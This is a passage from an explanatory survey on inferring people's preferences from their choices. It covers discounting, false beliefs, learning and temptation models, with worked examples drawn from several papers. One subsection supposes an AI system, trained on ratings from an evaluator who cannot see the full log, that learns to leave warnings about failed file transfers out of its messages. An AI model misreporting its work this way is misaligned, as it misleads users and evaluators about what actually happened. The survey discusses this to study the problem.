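for some function Φ that assigns a number to each state. They also prove that for any true reward function and any choice of Φ, a second reward function with these scores exists. One can build it by starting at the end of the episode and working backward. In the gym, the last row of the table comes from setting Φ to 30 in the state where she enjoys the benefits and to 0 elsewhere. They do not have an equally exact result for resolute agents, whose behavior can depend on the time.

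Two further theorems concern using an inferred reward function to predict what the same person would do, or should do, with a different discount function. If the new discount function differs from the original at any delay that could arise, there is some environment in which the observed behavior is inadequate for this prediction, whatever the true rewards are. At least one other reward function fits the behavior perfectly but gives a different answer under the new discount function.

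The other theorem covers nearly every environment, as long as the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away. For a person with k = 1, that weight is 1/2. An observer who wants the person's best plan with no discounting, or with any exponential rate except 0.5 per step, can therefore find a rival reward function under which a different plan is best. Evans and colleagues are in this position because they take a person's undiscounted rewards to be her values.

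The theorems concern only what can be inferred from the data alone. A rival reward function can fit the data perfectly and still be implausible. Few people buy gym memberships for the pleasure of buying them, so an observer who knows this can drop the last row of the table and favor the first. In Bayesian inference, this knowledge goes into the prior. But the choice between the rows then depends on the prior, and if the prior is wrong, observing more of her behavior won't correct it.

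The results also assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Skalse and Abate need this because hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that a reward of 1 every day forever would have infinite value. No state can therefore recur within an episode, since a state that could recur once could recur indefinitely. A smoker's Tuesday evening and Wednesday evening must count as different states, and the theorems allow a cigarette to have a different reward on each. An observer who assumes that a cigarette is worth the same on both evenings has information that the theorems do not provide.

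Observing more varied situations would also help. At a second gym, the exercise might be just as unpleasant but the benefits arrive one step later. The first person in the table would score exercising there at −16 + 30/3 = −6 and, with β = 1, would exercise on about one visit in 400. The last person would still score it at −1 and exercise on 27 percent of visits. Two gyms are therefore enough to tell the rows apart if the observer knows k.

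If he doesn't know k, he needs a third gym with an even longer delay. The true scores at the three gyms are −1, −6 and −8.5, which fall by 5 and then by 2.5. Under hyperbolic discounting, the ratio of the first fall to the second is (1 + 3k)/(1 + k), whatever the rewards are. Here the ratio is 2, so k = 1, and he can then calculate the rewards. This method works only if the exercise is equally unpleasant at all three gyms.

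### Impatience or dislike

Economists face the same problem when they estimate models of choice over time. In the work that Rawat and Rust survey, they try to recover a person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs together, often to predict the effect of an untried policy. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish car owners value and simulated the change. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on gas could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Buyers would save on the car immediately but pay more for gas for years, so a forecast like this depends on how they weigh the present against the future.

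One decision shows why that weight is hard to find. Each evening a person exercises or goes home. Going home leaves her unfit tomorrow, while exercising makes her fit with probability p. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, which Rawat and Rust derive from unobserved moods, her choices satisfy

log(P(exercise)/P(go home)) = u + δpD.

Here u is the immediate reward of exercising compared with going home, δ is the discount factor, and D is how much better tomorrow is if she is fit.

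The observer can work out D from what she does tomorrow if he assumes that staying in is worth 0 to her whether she is fit or unfit, an "anchor" assumption of the kind discussed earlier. Suppose she chooses tomorrow between going out and staying in, and stays in 10 percent of the time when fit and 50 percent when unfit. The formula then gives a value of 2.30 to being fit and 0.69 to being unfit, so D is 1.61.

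Now suppose p is 0.9 and she exercises on 40 percent of evenings. The equation becomes u + 1.45δ = −0.41, which has two unknowns. She may care nothing about tomorrow and find exercise slightly unpleasant (δ = 0, u = −0.41), or she may care about tomorrow as much as today and find exercise very unpleasant (δ = 1, u = −1.85). Observing more evenings of this kind would make the 40 percent estimate more precise, but it wouldn't help us tell which explanation is right.

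To determine both u and δ, the observer needs a variable that changes what exercise leads to but not how it feels tonight. Economists call the assumption that a variable doesn't affect the immediate reward an exclusion restriction. Say the gym has a second trainer, whose sessions make her fit with a probability of only 0.4, and she exercises on 25 percent of his evenings. Subtracting one trainer's equation from the other's removes u and leaves 0.80δ = 0.69, so δ is about 0.86 and u is about −1.65.

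These estimates are reliable only if the exclusion holds. A better trainer may well run a more enjoyable session, and if that is worth just 0.3 to her, the true discount factor is 0.49 and the observer would have mistaken her enjoyment for patience. The anchor can also fail. If staying in is worth −0.5 when she is unfit, D rises to 2.11 and the estimate of δ falls to 0.66. In both cases the wrong model would fit her choices perfectly. The calculation also assumes that she knows how likely each trainer is to make her fit.

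Present bias adds another unknown. On the quasi-hyperbolic curve, tomorrow has the weight βδ, where β is now the extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. An observer who sees only choices between tonight and tomorrow can learn only that product. With Laibson's values of 0.6 and 0.99 it is 0.594, which the observer could equally well read as steep exponential discounting. The two curves differ at the next step, where Laibson's gives a weight of 0.588 and the exponential one gives 0.353. To detect present bias, the observer needs choices with consequences at two delays, and something that changes the later consequence without affecting the earlier one.

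### Estimating the discount curve

Inferring only the discounting, with the rewards taken as known, is an easier problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) does this from the moments when a person switches from one action to another. She prefers the first action just before the switch and the second just after it, so the two should have equal value at the switch. The method searches for the discount curve that makes the values as nearly equal as possible at all the observed switches.

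The method was tested on two simulated problems. In the first, an investor chooses whether to spend her income or put it in the bank. In the second, someone moves along a line between a small nearby reward and a large distant one. With random noise added to the switching times, the mismatch across a grid of candidate curves was low around the curve that had generated the data. The method can therefore work when its assumptions hold, but the tests had no human participants, and few records of human behavior specify the rewards.

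Schultheis and colleagues also describe an argument that hyperbolic discounting can be rational. Suppose a person is promised a reward that might disappear at any moment, and the risk is constant but unknown to her. Each day that passes without a loss is evidence that the risk is low. Averaging over the possible risks gives her a hyperbolic discount curve, so she can give the same answers about the $100 and the $110 as the impulsive person in the earlier example without being inconsistent.

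The difference would appear on the thirtieth day, when the impulsive person takes the $100. The cautious one has seen the offer survive for a month, considers one more day safe, and waits. An observer who only asks people to choose between sums paid on different dates will miss this difference. He also has to watch whether they carry out their plans. The simulated agents in this study are the cautious type, who grow more patient with time. The method has not been tried on anyone who abandons a plan on impulse.

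Under stronger assumptions, it is possible to recover the discounting and the rewards together. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, consider an automated financial adviser that observes how a client divides her wealth between a stock and a bond, and how much she spends. They prove that her whole plan can determine both her utility functions and a discount curve of almost any shape, up to changes of scale and starting point.

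The proof works backward from the end of the plan. The share of wealth she holds in the stock at that point shows how strongly she dislikes risk, which fixes the shape of her utility for final wealth. Her spending then relates her utility for consumption to her utility for final wealth. How her decisions change over time gives the discount rate. In a simple case with no discounting and utility x^θ/θ, the share in the stock is (μ − r)/(σ²(1 − θ)), where μ − r is the stock's expected return above the bond's and σ is its volatility. If μ − r is 2 percent, σ is 20 percent and she holds 75 percent in the stock, then θ is 1/3.

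This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because they let the reward be any function of situation and action, while Cao and colleagues require utility to depend only on the amount of money spent and, apart from discounting, to be the same on every date. Wealth then affects what the client can do later but doesn't directly affect her enjoyment tonight, which is again an exclusion restriction. Cao and colleagues also assume that the adviser knows how the market behaves and has the client's error-free plan for every level of wealth. Their client keeps the discount weights she first gave each date, so, like the resolute gym member, she never gives in to temptation. Their estimation method assumes exponential discounting, though their proof does not.

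### Estimating how far ahead people look

A person may also neglect the future because she doesn't think far enough ahead. One can write this as a discount function too, with full weight on the next few steps and none on later ones, and Skalse and Abate's theorems apply to it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, try to infer both a reward function and a planning depth that changes from moment to moment.

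Kim and colleagues train several simulated planners on one shared reward function. Each planner adds up rewards explicitly over a fixed number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything beyond. A separate network weights the planners according to the current situation. The data came from two computer tasks. In one, 52 people crossed roads on foot within a 30-second limit, and the planners looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and planning depths ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The evaluation measured how often each model's most likely action matched the participant's on held-out maps and traffic scenarios.

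| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths, varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting foresight clearly improves the predictions, and letting it vary within an episode improves them further. The third and fourth models have the same number of parameters, so the 3 to 4 point difference between them is good evidence that the variation itself helps. As the last row shows, predicting people well does not require knowing what they value.

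The rewards inferred by the full model correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 on the road-crossing task and 0.86 on the highway task. Two runs of the same method agreed only slightly better, or no better. The new planner therefore changed the predictions much more than it changed the inferred rewards. This is reassuring if both methods are roughly right about what people want, but they could also agree because they share a mistake. Kim and colleagues also set the shaping term in their reward function to zero, so that differences in foresight would show up in the planners and not in the rewards. This is a reasonable assumption about people, but it was not inferred from their behavior.

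The links that Kim and colleagues report between foresight and personality are tentative. People whose inferred planning depth varied more were less anxious (a correlation of −0.30, p = 0.033), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for task score. On the highway, more impulsive drivers changed their planning depth more when close to the car ahead (0.42 after the same control, p = 0.003), but that measure of depth was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure, which should make them plan less far ahead.

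Such a test would be valuable because the model includes few other explanations for a risky move. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car may have looked only two steps ahead, or looked ten steps ahead and misjudged the car's speed.

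## Inferring preferences from people who act on false beliefs

When a person pays 10 dollars for a cold remedy, we can infer that the chance she gives it of working, multiplied by the value she places on a cure, is more than 10 dollars. She may give the remedy a 20 percent chance and value a cure at 100 dollars, which makes the remedy worth 20 dollars to her. The purchase fits equally well with her giving it a 60 percent chance and valuing a cure at 20 dollars, which makes it worth 12 dollars.

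Watching her choose at other prices reveals only the product of her belief and her value, not either one alone. If she will pay 12 but not 13, the first account is wrong, but a 20 percent chance and a value of 60 would fit, and so would certainty and a value of 12.

The difference matters when someone wants to help her. Suppose the real chance is 2 percent, so she is wasting her money under any of these explanations. A doctor then offers a treatment that works half the time and costs 20. If she values a cure at 60, the treatment is worth 30 to her and she should take it. If she values a cure at 20, the treatment is worth only 10 and she should keep her money.

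The usual solution is to assume that she is right about the chances. Economists call this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong identifying assumption. Here it would be badly misleading. An observer who knows that the remedy works 2 percent of the time, and assumes that she knows it too, must conclude that she values curing a cold at 500 or more. Similarly, if the smoker underestimates the harm, an observer who assumes she knows the true figures will infer that she cares less about her health than she does.

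### Beliefs as a probability distribution

The alternative is to make her beliefs one more unknown, as Evans and colleagues do with p(s), her probabilities for the possible states of the world. When she observes something, o, she updates them by Bayes' rule:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) p(o | s).

She then ranks her actions by their expected utility over the states she considers possible. Her starting distribution can be badly wrong, as with the walker who did not know the Noodle Shop was closed, but she reasons correctly from it.

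Seeing how a person responds to new evidence helps the observer somewhat, because the evidence changes the person's beliefs but not their values. Suppose a pharmacist recommends the remedy, and pharmacists recommend 90 percent of remedies that work and 50 percent of those that don't. The table shows three people who would each have paid 12 for the remedy before the recommendation.

| Belief that it works | Value of a cure | Highest price before | Belief after the recommendation | Highest price after |
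|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 12 | 31% | 18.6 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 73% | 14.6 |
| 100% | 12 | 12 | 100% | 12 |

The less she believed in the remedy at first, the more the pharmacist's recommendation raises the price she will pay, so an observer who sees her price before and after can work out her initial belief and her value. But the observer has to know what she heard and how she interprets it. If she ignores pharmacists, her price stays at 12, and an observer who assumes she trusts them will wrongly conclude that she was already certain the remedy worked.

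Beliefs can also change over a long sequence of actions. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) follows earlier work by Baker and colleagues in inferring a goal and a history of beliefs together. The observer scores each candidate pair by multiplying the prior probability of the goal, the probability of the beliefs given the state of the world, and the probability of each action given the goal and the beliefs at that moment. Since the observer may not know the state of the world either, it adds up the scores over every possible course of events.

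With three goals, four possible starting states and four possible beliefs about them, there are 48 candidate combinations before the agent has moved. The paper reduces the number by assuming that the agent knows the true state, which would leave 12 here. The assumption is useful when the agent knows more than the observer, because the observer can then infer where things are from her movements. But it also rules out false beliefs, so the method could not have explained the walk to the closed shop.

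### When the goal is known

A person's choices are evidence of what she believes if an observer already knows what she wants. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues infer what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The state is the score, the action is the direction, and the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. A server who favors one direction at a given score must then think it gives her a better chance of winning.

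For example, suppose that at a certain score she serves wide three times as often as down the middle. Under the Boltzmann rule, the wide serve is worth log(3)/β more to her. Since she values only winning, this is also how much higher she thinks her chance of winning is with the wide serve, about 5.5 percentage points if β = 20.

Knowing a person's reward is not enough to infer her beliefs. In a problem with ten states and three actions, by Rawat and Rust's count, it takes 300 numbers to describe her beliefs about what leads to what, but her policy supplies only 20. Anderson and colleagues therefore also restrict the form of the beliefs. The reward that the observer assumes must also be correct. If a player with a sore shoulder avoids a serve because it hurts, an observer who assumes she cares only about winning points would wrongly conclude that she thinks the serve loses points.

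In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) study people who misunderstand how their actions work, and use known goals as a first step toward inferring unknown ones. For example, someone who wants her room at 20 degrees might set the thermostat to 30 because she believes this heats the room faster. An observer who assumes that she understands thermostats would infer that she likes a very hot room.

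Their model is a close relative of the Boltzmann model, with action values

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state s′. Ordinarily E averages over the states that really follow the action. Here it averages over the states that the person *expects* to follow. Her mistakes are then nearly optimal behavior in an imaginary world, and the observer's first job is to find that world.

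The observer first watches a person perform tasks whose rewards are known, and searches for the beliefs about how the world works that make the person's actions most probable. The observer then holds those beliefs fixed and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to a new task. In principle, the method could skip the known tasks and infer beliefs and rewards together, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually makes the person's actual beliefs too hard to learn.

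A single known task is not enough either. If someone presses the right-hand key when her target is on the left, she may think the keys are swapped, or that this key takes her to the target wherever it is. A second task with the target on the right distinguishes these beliefs, since only a person who thinks the keys are swapped has a reason to press the left-hand key. Reddy and colleagues also try assuming that the person expects only outcomes that some available action could really produce. Under this assumption, she may be wrong about which key turns left, for example, but she does not expect any key to make her fly.

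In simulations on a grid, more training tasks made the inferred picture of the world more accurate, and the second remedy helped when the simulated person's picture was fairly close to reality. The test most relevant to values compared three observers of a simulated person with a distorted picture. The first assumed she understood the world and failed to learn her rewards. The second used the picture learned from known tasks and recovered her rewards accurately. The third inferred her picture and her rewards together, and did better than chance but much worse than the second observer. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

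They then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the known tasks. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they expected the game to be slower than it was. A program then used these inferred expectations to assist them. For each key press, it worked out where the player expected the craft to go and fired whichever thruster would actually take it there.

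With assistance, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that they inferred the players' beliefs accurately. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent, and a slower craft would probably help anyone, including a player who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to compute with.

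The experiment with people also did not test whether the method can discover what they value. Only the simulations tested this, and the researchers had built into them the kind of error that the method looks for.

Beliefs learned in one setting may not carry over to another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove a result of this kind for AI systems, even if the observer sees the utility of every outcome and the system is right about what its decisions do in the setting where it is observed. In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Two possible internal models of the system agree on everything observed so far but differ for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. For these patients, the two treatments have expected utilities of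 0.2 and 0.8 on the first model, and 0.8 and 0.4 on the second. The observer cannot tell which model the system has, and so cannot tell which treatment it would choose.

The observer can sometimes at least rule out a decision, more easily if the new condition was already common in the data. The result suggests that what an observer learns about Lunar Lander players in one version of the game may not hold in a version with strong winds.

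### Decisions under known uncertainty

The purchase of the remedy was hard to interpret because the observer did not know how likely the buyer thought it was to work. If the observer knows the chances a person is acting on, the person's uncertainty makes their preferences easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows this for yes-or-no decisions, in a framework called inverse decision theory.

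The main example is an emergency-room doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Only the relative severity of her two possible mistakes affects her decisions, so one number can describe her values. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from sending home a patient who is having a heart attack. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from treating and q(1 − c) from not treating, so treating is better when q is above c. A doctor who treats everyone whose probability is above 10 percent and nobody below it therefore has c = 0.1, and considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

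Clear cases reveal none of this. Every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and sends home one who certainly isn't, whatever value of c she has. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if all the cases are clear, no method can determine c, however many decisions it observes. What the observer needs is cases near the doctor's threshold. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to observe

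log(2/δ)/(p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c is 1, and 74 decisions will place c within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

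The approach can allow for some systematic mistakes. Suppose a doctor in a busy ward looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, which put a patient's risk of a heart attack at 8 percent. His ECG raises the risk to 60 percent, but she ignores it and sends him home. An observer who assumes she used the ECG would infer that c is above 0.6, meaning that she considers an unnecessary treatment worse than a missed heart attack. If the observer knows she ignored it, he can infer only that c is above 0.08. The same formula applies whenever the observer knows which information she uses, with q as the risk given that information. If the observer doesn't know, he can still find c under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

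All of this depends on the doctor being right about the probabilities, given the information she uses. Laidlaw and Russell assume that both she and the observer know how often each pattern of symptoms means a heart attack. Suppose instead that she thinks every risk is twice what it is, and treats patients when she believes the risk is at least 20 percent. She will start treating at a real risk of 10 percent, so the observer will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she considers it four times as bad. This is the trade-off between belief and value again, and observing more decisions of the same kind will not remove it.

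It also affects Laidlaw and Russell's proposal to test decisions for fairness. An observer could estimate c separately for patients with and without insurance to see whether the doctor weighs mistakes differently for the two groups. A gap between the estimates could mean that she cares less about one group, or that she has a false belief about how often its members have heart attacks. The patients would get the same treatment either way, but correcting the doctor's figures would help only in the second case.

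Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the doctor weighs outcomes by their probabilities, as expected utility theory requires, and they leave other accounts of choice under risk to later work. Within those limits, they show that uncertainty can help the observer, who can learn more about a doctor's values from a record of hard cases with known odds than from a much longer record of easy ones.

### People who are still learning

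Some false beliefs go away with experience. A new subscriber to a film service may not know what she likes, and she will watch some films she dislikes while she finds out. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences by seeing what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it. They consider two kinds of learner.

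The first is a no-regret learner. She may make many mistakes early on, but her average regret per choice shrinks toward zero, so in the long run she does almost as well as if she had always chosen the best option. Her favorite is easy to find because an observer can guess that it is whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the learner's own total regret.

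Her choices may never reveal her other preferences. Suppose she watches a thriller every night. She may love thrillers and get nothing from any other kind of film, or she may like all kinds equally and have no reason to switch. Her regret is zero and her record is the same in both cases, so the record wouldn't help an observer recommend a film on a night with no thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no method can guarantee a good estimate of a no-regret learner's full reward function.

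The second kind of learner follows the Boltzmann rule, using reward estimates that approach the truth over time. She keeps choosing her less favored options now and then, and the observer can infer how much she likes them from how often she picks them. If β is 1 and she ends up watching thrillers on 60 percent of evenings, comedies on 30 percent and documentaries on 10 percent, then she values thrillers 0.69 above comedies and comedies 1.10 above documentaries. Her preferences are easier to infer than those of a learner who settles on her favorite, because the observer can rank the runners-up only if the learner sometimes picks them.

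In this case, the observer just counts all her choices so far and applies the Boltzmann rule in reverse. Her early exploration distorts the count, but less so as she makes more choices. If she spent her first 50 evenings choosing at random among the three kinds, documentaries would make up about 22 percent of her first 100 evenings and about 11 percent of her first 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when her own errors shrink fast enough, the observer's average error also approaches zero. Their guarantee is weaker for options she hardly ever chooses, and it requires the observer to know β.

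These are theorems about idealized learners, and the study did not test them on people watching films. Both models also assume that the learning succeeds. The buyer of the cold remedy may never learn, because most colds clear up by themselves and each recovery seems to show that the remedy worked. After ten years of purchases, an observer who treated her as a no-regret learner would conclude that buying the remedy was her best option.

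### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of the models' output, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider similar in spirit to inverse reinforcement learning. The evaluator's ratings are the behavior from which the developer infers what she values. If the evaluator can see only part of what the AI system did, she has to guess the rest, and her ratings will reflect her beliefs as well as her values.

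Suppose an AI system moves a user's files to a new computer and sends her a closing message. She can't see the full log. A successful transfer is worth 10 to her and a failed one 0. From experience, she thinks transfers work 90 percent of the time when the message contains no warning and 50 percent of the time when it does. If she rates each job by its expected value, she gives a 9 to a job without a warning and a 5 to a job with one.

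A developer who treats her ratings as measures of what really happened will make a serious mistake. She gives a failed transfer a 9 if the system leaves out the warning, but gives a successful one a 5 if the system honestly includes it. Training on these ratings would reward the system for suppressing warnings. As it suppressed more of them, a message without a warning would become weaker evidence of success, so her 90 percent estimate, which may have been accurate at first, would become a false belief.

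If the developer knows what she saw and what she believed, he can again learn her values from the ratings. Let x be the value of a successful transfer and y the value of a failed one. Her two ratings give the equations 0.9x + 0.1y = 9 and 0.5x + 0.5y = 5, whose only solution is x = 10 and y = 0. Either equation alone has infinitely many solutions, so it helps that her evidence varies from job to job, just as it helped to see the remedy's buyer before and after the pharmacist's advice.

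She may think some outcomes are equally likely whatever the message contains. Suppose she always believes there is a 10 percent chance that the system deletes her backup copies. Then the same two ratings also fit values of 11 for a successful transfer, 1 for a failed one, and −10 for losing the backups, so the developer cannot tell from her ratings whether she minds losing the backups at all.

An obvious remedy is to let her read the full log for a sample of jobs and rate them again. Her new ratings would show what she values when she knows what happened, and comparing them with the old ones would show what she had believed. This takes her time, and it works only if she can understand the log. If she doesn't know that a line means the system deleted her backups, reading it won't change her rating.

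## Temptation, self-control and conflicting desires

A person can lapse even when she knows all the facts and no outcome is far enough away to discount. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman deciding what to have for lunch. In the morning, when she isn't hungry, she would rather have a vegetarian dish than a hamburger. By lunchtime she craves the hamburger. In this model her preferences stay the same all day, whereas a hyperbolic discounter's might have reversed by lunchtime. The hamburger tempts her, and resisting it takes effort she would like to avoid.

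### The cost of resisting

In the morning she chooses a restaurant, which fixes the menu A, and at lunchtime she chooses a meal from it. The menu is worth

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

to her, where x and y each range over the meals on the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer call u her commitment ranking, because u(x) is what a meal is worth when it is the only one available. They call v her temptation ranking. At lunch she picks the meal with the highest u + v. Her cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting meal and the one she picks.

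Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, and v is 0 for the vegetarian dish. The table gives the value of each menu when v for the hamburger is 4 (a mild craving) and when it is 8 (a strong one).

| Menu | Mild craving | Strong craving |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | 10 | 10 |
| Hamburger only | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 6 (she eats the vegetarian dish) | 4 (she eats the hamburger) |

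With a mild craving, she resists the hamburger, and the effort lowers her utility by 4. Taking it off the menu would make her better off by 4, even though she was never going to eat it. With a strong craving, resisting would lower her utility by 8 and leave her with 2, so she gives in and gets 4. Removing the hamburger would then make her better off by 6.

Her commitment ranking is the same in both columns, but an observer who saw only her lunches would not know that. With the mild craving, she looks like someone who has no cravings, and with the strong one, like someone who prefers hamburgers. If she chose with Boltzmann noise, the observer could learn from how often she picked each meal, but would learn only the difference in u + v between the two meals. In the mild case this difference is 2, which also fits a woman who slightly prefers the vegetarian dish and feels no temptation.

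He can learn more from her morning choices. Suppose he offers her a lottery that commits her to the vegetarian dish with probability 1/3 and to the hamburger otherwise. With the mild craving, she finds this as good as the menu with both, since 10/3 + 8/3 = 6. He can infer that resisting lowers the menu's value to her by two-thirds of the difference in value between the two meals. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that, apart from some special cases, preferences over menus of lotteries determine both u and v up to a common scale and the choice of zero points. The result is weaker for someone who can never resist. Her menu choices let an observer rank options by how much they tempt her, but not work out how strong her cravings are compared with her considered values.

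Choices between menus can also help distinguish temptation that is unpleasant to resist from hyperbolic discounting. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter has a reason to avoid an option only if she might choose it, but someone who finds resisting unpleasant will give something up to avoid an option she is sure to refuse. Gul and Pesendorfer's model therefore better describes a woman who takes a longer way home to avoid a bakery where she never buys anything.

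The formula depends on an assumption that Gul and Pesendorfer call Set Betweenness. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu combining them is no better than A and no worse than B. This makes sense if only the most tempting option matters, but Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might add up. She may like a menu of salad and cake just as much as a menu of salad and ice cream, but like a menu of all three less than either because two desserts are harder to refuse than one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that the assumption excludes plausible forms of temptation.

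### A short-run self and a long-run self

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) explains similar behavior with two selves. The short-run self cares only about the present, and the long-run self can restrain it at some loss of utility. The basic version of the model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. The model explains preference reversals and delays that economists had attributed to quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist when they had more on their minds.

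An observer could use that last effect to find out what tempts someone. Suppose a woman usually chooses fruit but chooses cake when she has to keep a long number in her head. If she preferred cake, she would choose it either way. If remembering the number makes temptation harder to resist without changing what she values, the option she chooses more often while remembering it is the tempting one. This assumption is another exclusion restriction, like the one involving the second gym trainer, and it can fail in the same way, because she may value cake more when she is under strain.

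Fudenberg and Levine's later paper *Timing and Self-Control* (2012) shows that a model whose short-run self cares only about the current period is too sensitive to when decisions happen. Suppose a woman orders dessert ten minutes before it arrives. Refusing it takes self-control if the model divides time into hours, because the dessert arrives in the current period, but takes none if the periods last five minutes, because it arrives in a later one. The problem goes away when the short-run self cares somewhat about the future. In the revised model, how hard it is to resist can also depend on how much self-control the person has used recently, so an observer who sees her give in one evening would need to know how much she had already used that day.

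### Inferring two reward functions

An inverse reinforcement learner can try to recover both sides of the conflict. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) considers a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. Her fast, automatic system 1 has a reward of 1 for the donut and 0 for the kale. Her slow, deliberate system 2 has a reward of −1 for the donut and 1 for the kale. She maximizes system 2's reward minus a control cost, which is ψ times the system 1 reward she gives up. The donut is therefore worth −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so she chooses the kale if ψ is below 2.

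Now suppose she chooses today what to eat tomorrow. Both systems discount exponentially, but system 1 discounts more steeply. With the discount factors in Peysakhovich's simulations (0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2), she chooses the kale if ψ is below 3.3. A dieter with ψ = 3 therefore eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow. Her choices reverse even though neither system's ranking does, because system 1's reward has less influence the further ahead she chooses.

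This suggests that the observer can separate the systems using choices she makes at different delays. From her choices about what to eat immediately, he can learn only a mixture of the two reward functions. When she chooses ten steps ahead, system 1's influence relative to system 2's is less than 1 percent of what it is for an immediate choice, so he sees system 2's rewards almost alone. He can then find what system 1 adds by comparing these choices with her immediate ones. If both systems discounted at the same rate, the mixture would be the same at every delay, and he would need other evidence, such as her choices among menus.

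Peysakhovich tested the idea, with ψ set to 5, on a simulated dieter walking across a grid that contains a donut and a kale smoothie. When she starts from the corner, she detours around the donut to reach the kale. If she starts close to the donut, she eats it.

The size of the detour depends on how the model calculates the control cost. Each step away from the donut reduces system 1's expected reward by an amount that depends on what she will do afterward. The "naive" version calculates this reduction as if every later step will head for the donut. Walking past it then incurs a control cost at every step, so she keeps well away. The "sophisticated" version uses the steps she will actually take, and she passes one square from the donut.

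Peysakhovich generated 50 noisy walks from each version, starting from points all over the grid, and fitted three models of the dieter to them. All three had the correct discount factors.

| Model the observer assumes | Walks from the naive version | Walks from the sophisticated version |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, with one reward function | Wrongly infers that she likes donuts | Wrongly infers that she likes donuts |
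| Two systems, naive | Correctly infers that only system 1 favors donuts | Wrong |
| Two systems, sophisticated | Gets the order of preferences right | Correctly infers that only system 1 favors donuts |

The rational model wrongly infers a positive reward for donuts because it has no other way to explain why she walks to the donut when she starts near it. An assistant that relied on this model would offer her a donut rather than nothing, although by system 2's rewards she would be better off with nothing. The naive model makes the same kind of mistake with the sophisticated walks, so a model that includes two systems can still fail if its details are wrong.

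The walks were simulated, and one of the fitted models always had exactly the right form, but fitting them was still hard. Methods that improved the fit step by step found poor answers, so Peysakhovich had to use a broader search. It is still unclear which version describes real people better, but it should be possible to test this because the two predict such different detours.

### When more scrolling means less value

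Online platforms usually infer what people want from what they click on and how long they stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examine what happens when a platform does this while trying only to make its users happy.

In their model, a user views items one after another. After each item there is a probability q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but she may not stop. Each item has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case she moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". If an item is worth V on average while she is still interested, and the time it takes is worth W to her elsewhere, then her expected session length T and the expected value S of her visit are

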